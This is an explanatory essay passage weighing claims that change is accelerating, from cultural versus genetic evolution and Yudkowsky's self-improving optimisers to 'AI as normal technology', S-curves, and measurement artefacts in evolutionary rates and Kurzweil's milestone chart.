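Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's average, h² is the share of that difference that the next generation inherits, and G is the length of a generation. In Gingerich's height example, S was 1% and h² was one half, so with 25-year generations people would grow taller by 0.02% a year. If people instead copied a skill once a year from others who were 1% better than average, and half of the advantage carried over, the skill would improve by 0.5% a year, or 25 times as fast. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which raises S, and teachers can correct mistakes, which raises h².

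Waring and Wood point out that someone can learn something and pass it on within seconds. But that is the shortest possible value of G, and often the wrong one. A rumour can pass through a thousand people in a day without improving, while an apprentice smith may need years before he can teach. The equation explains why culture can change faster, but finding out how much faster requires measuring real artefacts and habits.

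Their comparison of mutation rates is less helpful. They put the genetic rate at half a mutation per billion letters per year and the cultural rate at 11%. The genetic rate is for a single letter. Across both copies of a person's genome, it comes to about 75 new mutations per generation, so nearly everyone is born with new mutations. The two rates therefore do not measure the same thing.

Displacement requires more than a difference in speed, so Waring and Wood rely on cultural pre-emption, their term for people solving a problem before natural selection can act on it. A genetic solution then no longer gives any advantage. For example, Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth. This weakens selection against difficult births, and a daughter born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a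 major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, a statement on the 2025 version of the theory, gives eyeglasses as another example.

In the preprint, Waring and Wood divide the shift into three stages. At first, genes limited how much culture people could learn. Later, genes and culture reinforced each other, because bigger brains could hold more culture and more culture made bigger brains more useful. In the third stage, culture pre-empts genetic change. They think humans have recently entered this stage and are far from completing it.

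They also propose a way to track the shift. If η²_C is the share of the differences between people that culture explains, and η²_G is the share that genes explain, then

T_P = η²_C / (η²_C + η²_G).

Suppose culture explains 20% of the variation in some trait and genes explain 40%. T_P is then 20 / (20 + 40), or one third. It should approach 1 as culture comes to explain far more of the variation than genes do. Waring and Wood have not yet shown that T_P is rising, and they concede that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits.

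The index, T_P, may not measure how much a society relies on culture, because it is based on differences between people. If every child in a country receives the same vaccines, vaccination explains none of the variation in survival, even though the whole population depends on it. A society could therefore rely more and more on culture while T_P fell. In the university's statement, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country of residence matters more to how their life turns out. The answer depends on which people are compared, because country of residence can't explain differences between people who live in the same country.

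### Yudkowsky's succession of optimisers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, attributes the jumps in the speed of change more to what does the designing than to where information is kept. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he calls natural selection and human intelligence "optimization processes", meaning processes that find the rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. He says natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

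Brains alone did not make this difference. A cat learns all its life, but its knowledge disappears when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. Human brains can design an enormous range of things, and speech and writing let the results accumulate. So even in Yudkowsky's version, the speed of human invention depends partly on culture.

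Yudkowsky separates designs from the process that produces them. Evolution has produced increasingly complex animals, but with few exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, those animals didn't change how natural selection itself works. Science and writing have made people better at thinking, but scientists use much the same brain as the first farmers did. Progress within each epoch can accelerate because one invention helps with the next, even though the process that produces them stays the same. He expects a much larger break if an AI can rewrite its own design, since every improvement could then make the AI better at finding more.

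A simple equation shows what this would change. Let x stand for the level of design reached so far and k for the power of whatever is doing the designing, with

dx/dt = k.

If k is fixed, x grows by the same amount each year. (This leaves out improvements in tools, which would make growth faster even with a fixed designer.) If the designer improves itself, k depends on x. When k is proportional to the square root of x, x grows with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. When k is proportional to x, growth is exponential, and when it is proportional to x², growth is hyperbolic. Knowing that the designer improves itself isn't enough to tell which case applies, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate that would settle it.

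He answers people who expect each improvement to be much harder than the last by arguing that natural selection produced humans from earlier apes under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how to divide the path from ape to human into equal steps. He calls the whole argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. Readers who commented on the essay under its other title, *Optimization and the Singularity*, asked for formal models.

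The analogy gives a reason not to extrapolate too confidently from the past. In *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary dialogue, a sceptic who has only watched natural selection sees no reason why brains should search any faster, since finding good designs has always taken millions of years. His opponent replies that natural selection was only the first optimiser, and an accidental one. For similar reasons, Yudkowsky is reluctant to project past growth curves onto self-improving AI, even curves with jumps like those of the economist Robin Hanson. But the sceptic's mistake is a single case, so it shows that a new optimiser can be much faster, not that the next one will be. The dispute over a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities modelled on the human one, relies heavily on the same case.

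*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* questions whether intelligence is so far ahead of evolution even now. It points out that aircraft come nowhere near birds and insects in energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. Yet aircraft fly faster and carry more than any bird, and engineers achieved this within decades. People progress fastest towards goals they choose for themselves, and often find it much harder to match what evolution has produced.

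### Human genes kept changing

Hawking's statement that human DNA has not detectably changed in ten thousand years is wrong. The milk-digestion variant became common within that period because people had started keeping dairy animals. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from people alive today. They found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably changed how common a variant was.

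*Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, a 2007 paper by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, had gone further. It concluded that human genetic adaptation had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years, to perhaps a hundred times its earlier rate. When a helpful variant spreads quickly, a long stretch of neighbouring DNA spreads with it. Reproduction breaks up that stretch over many generations, so long unbroken stretches are a sign of recent selection. Among 3.9 million genetic markers, the team found too many such stretches for the rate of adaptation to have been constant. If adaptation had always been that fast, humans would have much less genetic variety than they do, and would differ from chimpanzees by an implausibly large number of helpful changes.

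They explained much of this by population growth. In a population of N people, if each copy of the genome has a chance u of gaining a new helpful mutation, about 2Nu such mutations appear per generation. Each has a probability of roughly 2s of escaping early loss by chance, where s is the advantage it gives. The number that go on to spread is then

2Nu × 2s = 4Nus per generation.

Ten times as many people produce ten times as many successful mutations. Farming increased the human population many times over and brought new foods and crowded settlements where diseases spread easily. Culture would then have sped up genetic evolution instead of replacing it.

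The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Recent selection is easier to find than ancient selection because old stretches of DNA have already broken up, although Hawks and his co-authors tried to allow for this. In 2011, Ryan Hernandez and colleagues found that helpful new mutations had rarely swept through the whole human population. The two results are partly compatible, because selection can make hundreds of variants more common without spreading any of them to everyone.

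Waring and Wood's 2021 review lists many genetic changes that culture brought about. Culture can also pre-empt some genetic changes while accelerating others. For example, surgery weakens selection against difficult births, while crowded cities strengthen selection for resistance to disease. The review *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* therefore treats genes and culture as a joint process that is faster and stronger than either alone. Genes influence what people learn, and this learning changes which genes are useful.

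So culture has not replaced genes. They still change, perhaps faster than before, and they still build the brains that culture depends on. The claim about speed holds up better against this objection. Even if human genetic adaptation became a hundred times faster, Hawking's one bit a year would rise only to 100, well below 10,000 bits a year, the lowest estimate for lasting, useful books. Milk is a smaller example of the same difference in speed. The genetic ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood took thousands of years to spread, but a herder could learn in a season to make cheese or yoghurt, which contain less of it.

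A problem with the idea of a jump is that a new medium can exist for a very long time before change speeds up. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, so people or their ancestors were probably passing on toolmaking skills by then. According to Waring and Wood, stone tools then stayed almost unchanged for nearly 2 million years, probably because the toolmakers' inherited abilities limited what they could learn. Writing is about 5,000 years old, yet Hawking singles out the last 300 years for the growth of knowledge. Larger brains, larger populations or better institutions may be what finally speeds up change.

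## The view that AI is a fast but ordinary technology

People who regard AI as an ordinary technology accept that it is improving fast, and some of them think it will matter as much as electricity did. But they expect its effects to lag behind its invention by decades, as the effects of writing did by millennia.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions can change what they do with it. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

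### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. Companies build products from these methods. People then adopt the products, which means learning to use them in daily work, not just having access to them. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of an early product, and individuals making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

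The slowest stage matters most, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, one after another, for a total of 30. If researchers finished the first stage ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 28.2 years, whereas halving the last stage would reduce it to 20.

The stages overlap in practice, because early users find faults and developers go back to fix them. How fast this loop can run depends on how much harm mistakes can do. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system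 can't simply read it. And new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies won't let anyone scale up at will.

Access can spread much faster than use. A September 2025 guide in the paper's companion newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had used its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on any given day almost a year after release. The guide adds that use rose dramatically once OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the program choose the model automatically. This slightly weakens the paper's case, because a product change quickly overcame what had looked like a slow-changing human habit.

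Other barriers are harder to remove. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious, and no rival can set up a second system. The later stages may go much faster where new firms can enter freely, because a new law firm or software company can organise itself around AI from its first day and take customers from older ones.

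Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason to doubt that AI will automate much of the economy all at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Machines might eventually do everything people are paid to do today without making human work unnecessary, because by then people would be paid for other things. This argument assumes that people can find and learn the new tasks before machines do, as they generally have in the past.

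### How factories took up electricity

The main historical precedent is the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this change from accounts by engineers and factory owners. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

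Manufacturers probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883, a year after Edison started selling it, but at first they just used motors to turn the old shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually each machine its own motor. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, this last change finally let owners arrange machines by the flow of materials and work instead of along a shaft.

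The economist Paul David (1990) compared this delay with the slow effect of computers on productivity. He found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. The table shows these shares alongside the productivity figures that Devine reports.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
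|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, began to rise.

The timing fits the idea that the gains had to wait for new factory layouts, but it can't prove that, since much else changed in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that it is hard to tell how electricity affected individual factories because the census's original manufacturing records were destroyed.

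The delay also had causes other than reorganisation. Steam at first remained cheaper than electricity for factories that needed a lot of power, and a new layout could require a new building. By contrast, a firm can rent AI by the month. An IMF article (2025) also compares AI with steam and electricity, and describes AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest. The comparison is a good reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't justify expecting one of 40 years.

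### Growth towards a ceiling

Electric motors spread through factories slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as factories approached full electrification. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, and Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, think all growth ends this way because whatever grows uses up something limited, such as customers, energy or the room for improvement in a design. They therefore expect every exponential curve to turn out to be the first part of an S-curve.

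The standard S-curve is the logistic. If x is the size of the growing quantity, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling, then

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K).

The term in brackets is the share of the room that is still left. It is close to 1 at the start, so growth is nearly exponential, and it shrinks to zero as x approaches K. From a starting value x₀, the size after t years is

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e^(−rt)).

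Suppose that something starts at 1 and grows at first by 50% a year, which makes r equal to ln 1.5, or 0.405.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| 15 | 81.6 | 305 | 438 |

After five years, the quantity with a ceiling of 100 is only 6% smaller than the one without a ceiling, so someone whose measurements could be wrong by 10% could not tell them apart. Ten years later, the quantity without a ceiling is more than five times as large as the other.

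This is a good argument against extending a young trend far into the future, but it works equally well against predicting when the trend will slow. The same five years of data fit a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling at all. To predict a slowdown, a forecaster needs other evidence of where the limit lies.

In 2002 Modis fitted both exponential and logistic curves to 13 lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. He preferred the logistic, partly on grounds of common sense, and concluded that the pace of change had already reached its maximum and would decline. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used Modis's lists to argue that change would keep accelerating. The lists can't show which of them is right, because nobody has an independent estimate of the ceiling for this kind of change.

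Smil relies more on particular technologies, whose limits engineers often know. In one of his examples, the speed of travel between continents rose 25-fold in 58 years, from about 35 kilometres an hour on the fast liners of 1900 to about 885 on the Boeing 707 in 1958. Another 58 years of the same growth would have brought airliners to more than 22,000 kilometres an hour by 2016, but they still fly at about the speed of the 707 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Nobody knows of a comparable barrier for AI, or how far away it would be.

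### When a chain of S-curves keeps growing

Kurzweil replies that when one technology levels off, another starts a new S-curve from a higher point. In computing, he counts five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computers kept getting faster through all five, although each had limits.

For such a chain to add up to exponential growth, successive ceilings have to rise by a steady factor at steady intervals. If each new technology has a ceiling m times as high as the last and takes over after T years, then the chain grows in the long run at an average rate of

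ln m / T.

| Each new ceiling is | Wait for the next technology | Growth of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the last | 10 years | exponential, 26% a year |
| 10 times the last | 20 years | exponential, 12% a year |
| 10 times the last | doubles each time | slower than exponential |
| higher by a fixed amount | 10 years | linear |

Growth depends heavily on the waits between new technologies. If a new technology brings a tenfold gain every ten years, the first chain grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ in 150 years. If the waits are instead 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, it grows by a factor of only 10,000 in the same time. For growth to accelerate, as Kurzweil expects, the waits must get shorter or the gains larger. That is harder if each new technology takes more research to find than the one before.

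People also have to want the next technology enough to pay for it. Concorde started a new curve for air travel in 1976 by carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound, but only two airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003 because it cost too much to run. Some limits also apply to every successor. Once a factory ran entirely on electricity, for example, better motors could not electrify it any further.

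A chain of S-curves can itself be part of a larger S-curve. In his 2002 paper, Modis described the growth of complexity as seven successive logistic processes within one larger logistic. Kurzweil is right that a field can keep growing after one technique reaches its limits, but he gives no reason why the next technique must arrive on time. Computing may also be a favourable example, because it is famous for having kept up its growth.

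Inventions also differ in whether they help start the next curve. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while it spreads. Once everyone has light bulbs, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. Other inventions affect growth for longer, and judging by the paper's full title, these include the dynamo and the microscope. A microscope helps researchers make the further discoveries that a chain of curves needs.

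### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Unlike Modis and Smil's arguments, Narayanan and Kapoor's doesn't depend on AI methods approaching a ceiling. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if it keeps improving rapidly, so in 2025 they told readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

In the original essay they did suggest some limits on how fast methods advance. For example, AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, on which today's systems are built. They have since conceded more about speed. In the 2025 guide they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was telling machine-learning researchers, in *What will be left for us to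 work on?*, that AI's abilities in software engineering and in AI research itself were advancing very rapidly. He still thought the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to continue improving quickly and plan to test regularly whether it can do open-ended research, as an early warning. So far, they see rapid improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This early evidence comes from two case studies and is a weak guide to later models.

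Their position on AI self-improvement is not entirely consistent. In the main text of the 2025 guide, they argue that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. But if the outside obstacles were as firm as the main text suggests, self-improvement should make little difference to the thesis.

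### What would count against them

The two authors make the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, objects that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be as good at forecasting as anything can be. The two authors reply that they mean trained teams with tools, and that such teams already come close to the limit that chance sets on any forecast.

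If an AI forecast elections better than any team, that would show that they had underestimated what AI can do. It would be weaker evidence against their claim that society changes slowly, since forecasting elections well doesn't make a hospital reorganise any faster.

That central claim is harder to test. They describe it as almost a tautology to anyone who shares their assumptions, and few people would deny that technologies affect the world only when someone uses them. The timescale is easier to test. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the large effects will come "over a period of decades, not months or years". The strongest evidence against him would be a short delay between a new AI ability and its effects in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals, courts and manufacturers reorganised their work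 around AI within a few years, and output per hour rose sharply across the economy, electrification would no longer be a good guide.

Small effects in the first few years are much weaker evidence in his favour, because slow and fast technologies can both start small. In 1899, some 16 years after manufacturers began using electric motors, the motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power. An observer could not have told from that figure how much they would supply 30 years later.

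## Whether the acceleration is produced by how it is measured

Biologists often measure evolution by comparing fossils thousands or millions of years apart in age, while economists and engineers measure output and technology over years or decades. This difference can make recent change look much faster than ancient change even if nothing sped up.

### The rate–interval effect

In 1983 Philip Gingerich compiled rates of evolution from sources ranging from fossils to laboratory experiments. The longest intervals were about ten million times as long as the shortest, and rates tended to be higher over shorter intervals. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed and reports the same pattern in the evolution of body parts, in changes to DNA and in the formation of new species.

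Simple arithmetic can produce it. A rate is an amount of change d divided by the elapsed time t, so

log(rate) = log d − log t.

If the amount of change, d, does not depend on the time interval, t, the average of log d is the same at every interval, and a plot of log rate against log time has a slope of −1. For example, if pairs of animals always differ by 0.1 on the logarithmic scale (about 10%), their rate is 1,000 darwins when they lived 100 years apart, 10 darwins at 10,000 years, and 0.1 darwins at a million years. More generally, if d grows in proportion to tᵇ, the slope is b − 1. The rate is the same at every interval only if change builds up steadily (b = 1), and it rises with the interval only if change accelerates (b > 1).

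In his 2001 paper, Gingerich simulated three kinds of history to show how the slope depends on the way change builds up. In the first, every change is in the same direction, in the second the direction is random, and in the third each change reverses the one before. The table applies his slopes to a trait that changes by 0.1% each year.

| Interval | Always the same direction (slope 0) | Random direction (slope −0.5) | Back and forth (slope −1) |
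|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 darwins | 1,000 darwins | 1,000 darwins |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 years | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

The yearly step is the same size in all three columns and never changes. Someone who measured the third trait over one year and its ancestral form over 10,000 years would find an apparent ten-thousandfold acceleration.

Data from real organisms look most like the third column. Gingerich found slopes of −1.05 for studies of recent populations, −1.20 for field mice collected in Michigan over the past century, and −1.02 for fossils. He thinks these slopes reflect how organisms evolve, with traits often changing by 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations in a single generation but staying within narrow limits for millions of years.

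He illustrates this with the body size of mammals. The smallest shrew and the blue whale differ by roughly 100 standard deviations, or 1,000 steps of 0.1 standard deviations each. If mammals started in the middle of this range and took one such step in a random direction every generation, they would spread over the whole range in about 65,000 generations. Modern kinds of mammals have existed for at least 10 million generations, so on this estimate they have spent more than 99% of their history moving within a range they had already filled.

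The effect is large enough to matter for the comparison between Haldane's horse tooth and an economy that grows 2% a year. The economy's rate is over half a million times higher, but it is measured over an interval 16 million times shorter. If the average tooth size in a herd differed by 2% from one year to the next, perhaps because of a dry summer, its rate of change would be 19,800 darwins, the same as the economy's.

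An economy and a tooth can change at the same rate over one year but at very different rates over a century. An economy that grows 2% a year for a century becomes seven times as large, and its rate is still 19,800 darwins. A tooth that is only 2% larger after a century has a rate of 198 darwins. Perreault therefore corrected for the length of the interval when he compared artefacts with animals.

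The rate–interval effect also appears in rates calculated entirely from fossils. Two fossils from 50 million years ago, for example, tend to give a higher rate if they lived close together in time. Harmon and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that short intervals give higher rates because they are more recent and evolution has sped up. They warn that plots of rates against intervals lead researchers to "confuse the young with the fast". Evolution may still have sped up, but such a plot is not evidence that it did.

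### Shuffling the changes

Measurement error makes the effect stronger. If the true difference between two samples is D and the error in measuring it is e, the calculated rate is

(D + e) / t = D/t + e/t.

The error comes from rulers, small samples and damaged specimens, so it should not grow with the time between samples. A 1% error adds about 10,000 darwins to a rate measured over one year but only 0.01 darwins to a rate measured over a million years. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out in most collections of rates, because researchers usually record only the size of the change, not its direction.

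O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, tested how much of the pattern such errors could explain. They took their approach from a statistical puzzle that Karl Pearson described in 1897. A biologist divides the lengths of thigh bones and shin bones by the length of the upper arm bone and finds that the two ratios are closely correlated, not knowing that an imp has shuffled the bones among the skeletons. The ratios are still correlated because they share a denominator.

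O'Meara and Beaulieu did the imp's work on five sets of published rates. They separated each rate into an amount of change and an interval, shuffled the amounts at random among the intervals, and divided again. (H. David Sheets and Charles Mitchell had used a similar procedure in 2001, when they argued that change unrelated to elapsed time is enough to produce the effect.) To both the real and the shuffled rates they fitted the curve

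rate = h/t + mt + b,

where h/t is the part that error would produce, mt is a trend and b is a constant rate.

The largest set had 5,886 records of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. The curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. Curves fitted to shuffled data, in which a change in water fleas over one summer might be paired with the time interval between two dinosaurs, explained an average of 85.6% of the variation in the real rates. As a check, O'Meara and Beaulieu simulated 25,000 family trees of species with a constant rate of new species formation and no measurement errors. The plot for these simulations was flat, and the falling curve appeared only after shuffling.

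The closeness of 85.6% and 86.9% slightly understates how much the real pairing of changes with intervals matters. The intervals in such a collection vary far more than the amounts of change do, so dividing by time produces most of the variation in rates whatever happened to the animals. Shuffling leaves 14.4% of the variation unexplained and the real data leave 13.1%, so the real pairing accounts for about a tenth of the remainder. That share is small, but O'Meara and Beaulieu found it statistically significant, and it came mostly from the longest intervals.

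For DNA, the shuffled data explained substantially less than the real data, so elapsed time is more informative there. This makes sense, because mutations build up in a lineage whether or not its body changes shape. For body traits, however, Harmon and colleagues report that Kinnison and Hendry ran their own randomisation tests in 2001 and concluded that the pattern was stronger than error would produce.

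Shuffling shows that the amount of change is nearly unrelated to the interval, but not why. O'Meara and Beaulieu blame noise, noting that rates measured over exactly the same interval typically vary by 59% of their mean. But they admit that this figure does not separate error from natural variation, and the rates come from different species, which may have evolved at different speeds. Shuffling would give the same result if animals fluctuated within fixed limits, as Gingerich believes they do, or if the choice of specimens were biased. Gould suggested in 1984 that such a bias arises because palaeontologists compare only fossils similar enough to seem related, which leaves the largest changes out of the long intervals.

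For a comparison with technology, it doesn't matter whether the short-term changes are errors or real fluctuations, because neither accumulates over longer periods.

### How much elapsed time explains

De Lisle and Svensson (2025) give the strongest recent statement of the sceptical view in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*. They reanalysed six published data sets and concluded that variation in elapsed time alone explains over 99% of the variation in rate–time relationships.

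This figure is easy to misread. De Lisle and Svensson started from an identity that follows from the definition of a rate:

Cov(log(d/t), log t) = Cov(log d, log t) − Var(log t).

The left side measures how strongly rates fall as intervals grow. The first term on the right measures how strongly change builds up with time, and the second measures how much the intervals in a data set differ. They calculated all three for each of the six sets to see which term on the right better predicted the left side. The spread of the intervals predicted 99.5% of the differences between the sets, and the build-up of change predicted 10.6%.

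But this is a regression through six points, and one of them, the body-size data, covers a far wider range of intervals than the others. When De Lisle and Svensson left it out, the 99.5% fell to 39%.

Their results for the separate data sets are more informative.

| Data set | Records | Slope of log rate against log time |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | 5,392 | −1.02 |
| Sexual traits over 3 to 26 generations | 23 | −1.31 |
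| Formation of genera in the fossil record | 90 | −0.24 |
| Family trees of species, first set | 114 | −0.53 |
| Family trees of species, second set | 434 | −1.04 |
| Changes within one generation | 302 | −0.83 |

A slope of −1 means that change does not build up with time. The slopes for the fossil genera and the first set of family trees are clearly shallower, so diversity did accumulate in those cases. The last row comes mostly from harvested, long-lived fish measured over less than one generation. Nothing can have evolved in so short a time, yet the "rates" still fall as the interval grows, with a slope statistically indistinguishable from −1.

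The biologist Thomas Hansen infers more from the slopes than De Lisle and Svensson think is possible. In his 2024 paper, as they describe it, he distinguishes three modes of evolution, each with its own time scale. Over short intervals the slope should be near 0, as in steady change in one direction. Over intermediate intervals it should approach −1, as when selection holds a trait near a fixed optimum. Over the longest intervals it should rise to about −0.5, as in a random walk. On this reading, the rate–interval effect would reflect how evolution works at each time scale.

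De Lisle and Svensson tested this by fitting three connected straight lines to the body-size data. The slopes were −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from Hansen's values. A curve with seven breaks fitted much better than one with two. De Lisle and Svensson also point to the sexual traits, which should have had a slope near 0 over so few generations, although there are only 23 records of them.

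The test counts against Hansen's exact numbers more than against his general idea, since the middle slope is still the steepest, as he predicted. Measurement error pushes the slope over short intervals towards −1, which could turn an underlying slope of 0 into −0.72. De Lisle and Svensson's own simulations also show that mixing lineages under different strengths of selection shifts the slopes. Their better argument is that very different processes can give the same slope. A random walk gives −0.5 whether the trait itself wanders by chance or selection makes it follow a wandering optimum, so biologists can't tell from the slope which happened.

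Both sides agree that a falling slope can occur even if the pace of evolution does not change. In De Lisle and Svensson's simulation of pure chance, the underlying rate was constant, but the rates calculated for single lineages still fell as the interval grew.

### Kurzweil's milestone chart

The best-known chart of accelerating change has a similar problem. *Countdown to Singularity*, from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

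Suppose that the milestones on a list happened 1,000 million, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago. The gaps between them are 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years, each exactly nine tenths of the earlier milestone's age. The points therefore lie on a perfect straight line, whatever the milestones were. In general, if each milestone is k times as old as the next, then

gap = age × (1 − 1/k).

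| Each milestone is older than the next by a factor of | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The gap between one milestone and the next can never exceed the age of the first, because the next also lies in the past. Kurzweil's chart covers about eight powers of ten, and gaps of 0.50 and 0.99 times the age differ by only about a third of one power of ten. Any list that spreads its milestones over the powers of ten will therefore look like a straight line on such a chart.

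The chart is not completely circular, however. If milestones had occurred every 50 million years for the past billion, and the list included them all, the gaps would be equal and the line would be flat. The straight slope means the lists become denser towards the present. The dispute is over whether this is because milestones became more frequent or because the compilers included more of the recent ones.

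A compiler can produce the line from a history with no acceleration. Suppose one important event has happened every thousand years, on average, for the past billion years. The compiler includes every event that is 1,000 years old, one in ten of those 10,000 years old, one in a hundred of those 100,000 years old, and so on. The list will contain about 2.3 events from each tenfold range of ages, or about 14 in all, and the gaps between them will shrink in proportion to their age.

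Turney suggests reasons why lists might contain fewer inventions from earlier periods. He mentions that recent times are better recorded and that larger populations contain more innovators, so inventions can become more frequent even if no individual invents faster.

This imaginary history is too extreme to believe, because it requires microbes a billion years ago to have produced something as important as the printing press every thousand years, with nearly all of it now forgotten or ignored. Some of the crowding of events towards the present is probably real, but we can't tell from the chart how much is real and how much comes from fading records.

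If the compilers' point of view produced the line, it should lead to whatever date they lived in. In *The Technium*, an online book in progress, Kevin Kelly objects that any log–log graph of this kind puts the singularity at "now". Kevin Drum demonstrated the problem in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

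Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and repeated the answer in 2006 in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He says that one cannot validly extend a straight line on a logarithmic time axis, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He says forecasts should use an ordinary time axis and check that the trend has not reached a limit. This answers Drum's objection but gives up the chart as evidence about the future. It doesn't answer the objection about the past, since a line that depends on the viewer's date is poor evidence of acceleration in any period.

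Kurzweil points instead to a chart of how quickly people adopted new communication technologies. By his figures, the telephone took about half a century to reach a quarter of Americans, and the Web took seven years. These times don't depend on how long ago the invention appeared, so they avoid the arithmetic problem in the milestone chart, but they can still be skewed by a selection effect. In 2005, an invention from 1990 could appear on such a chart only if it had reached a quarter of Americans within 15 years, while an invention from 1900 could have taken a century. Slow recent inventions are therefore left out unless the compiler includes those that have not yet reached that share.

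### Many lists and one point of view

Some critics suspected Kurzweil of choosing milestones that fitted his line. Kurzweil (2006) answers that he plotted fourteen lists of milestones, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He says most of their compilers did not discuss acceleration. The lists differ on when language and agriculture began and how long the Cambrian explosion lasted, but he reports that together they still gave "a very pervasive straight line".

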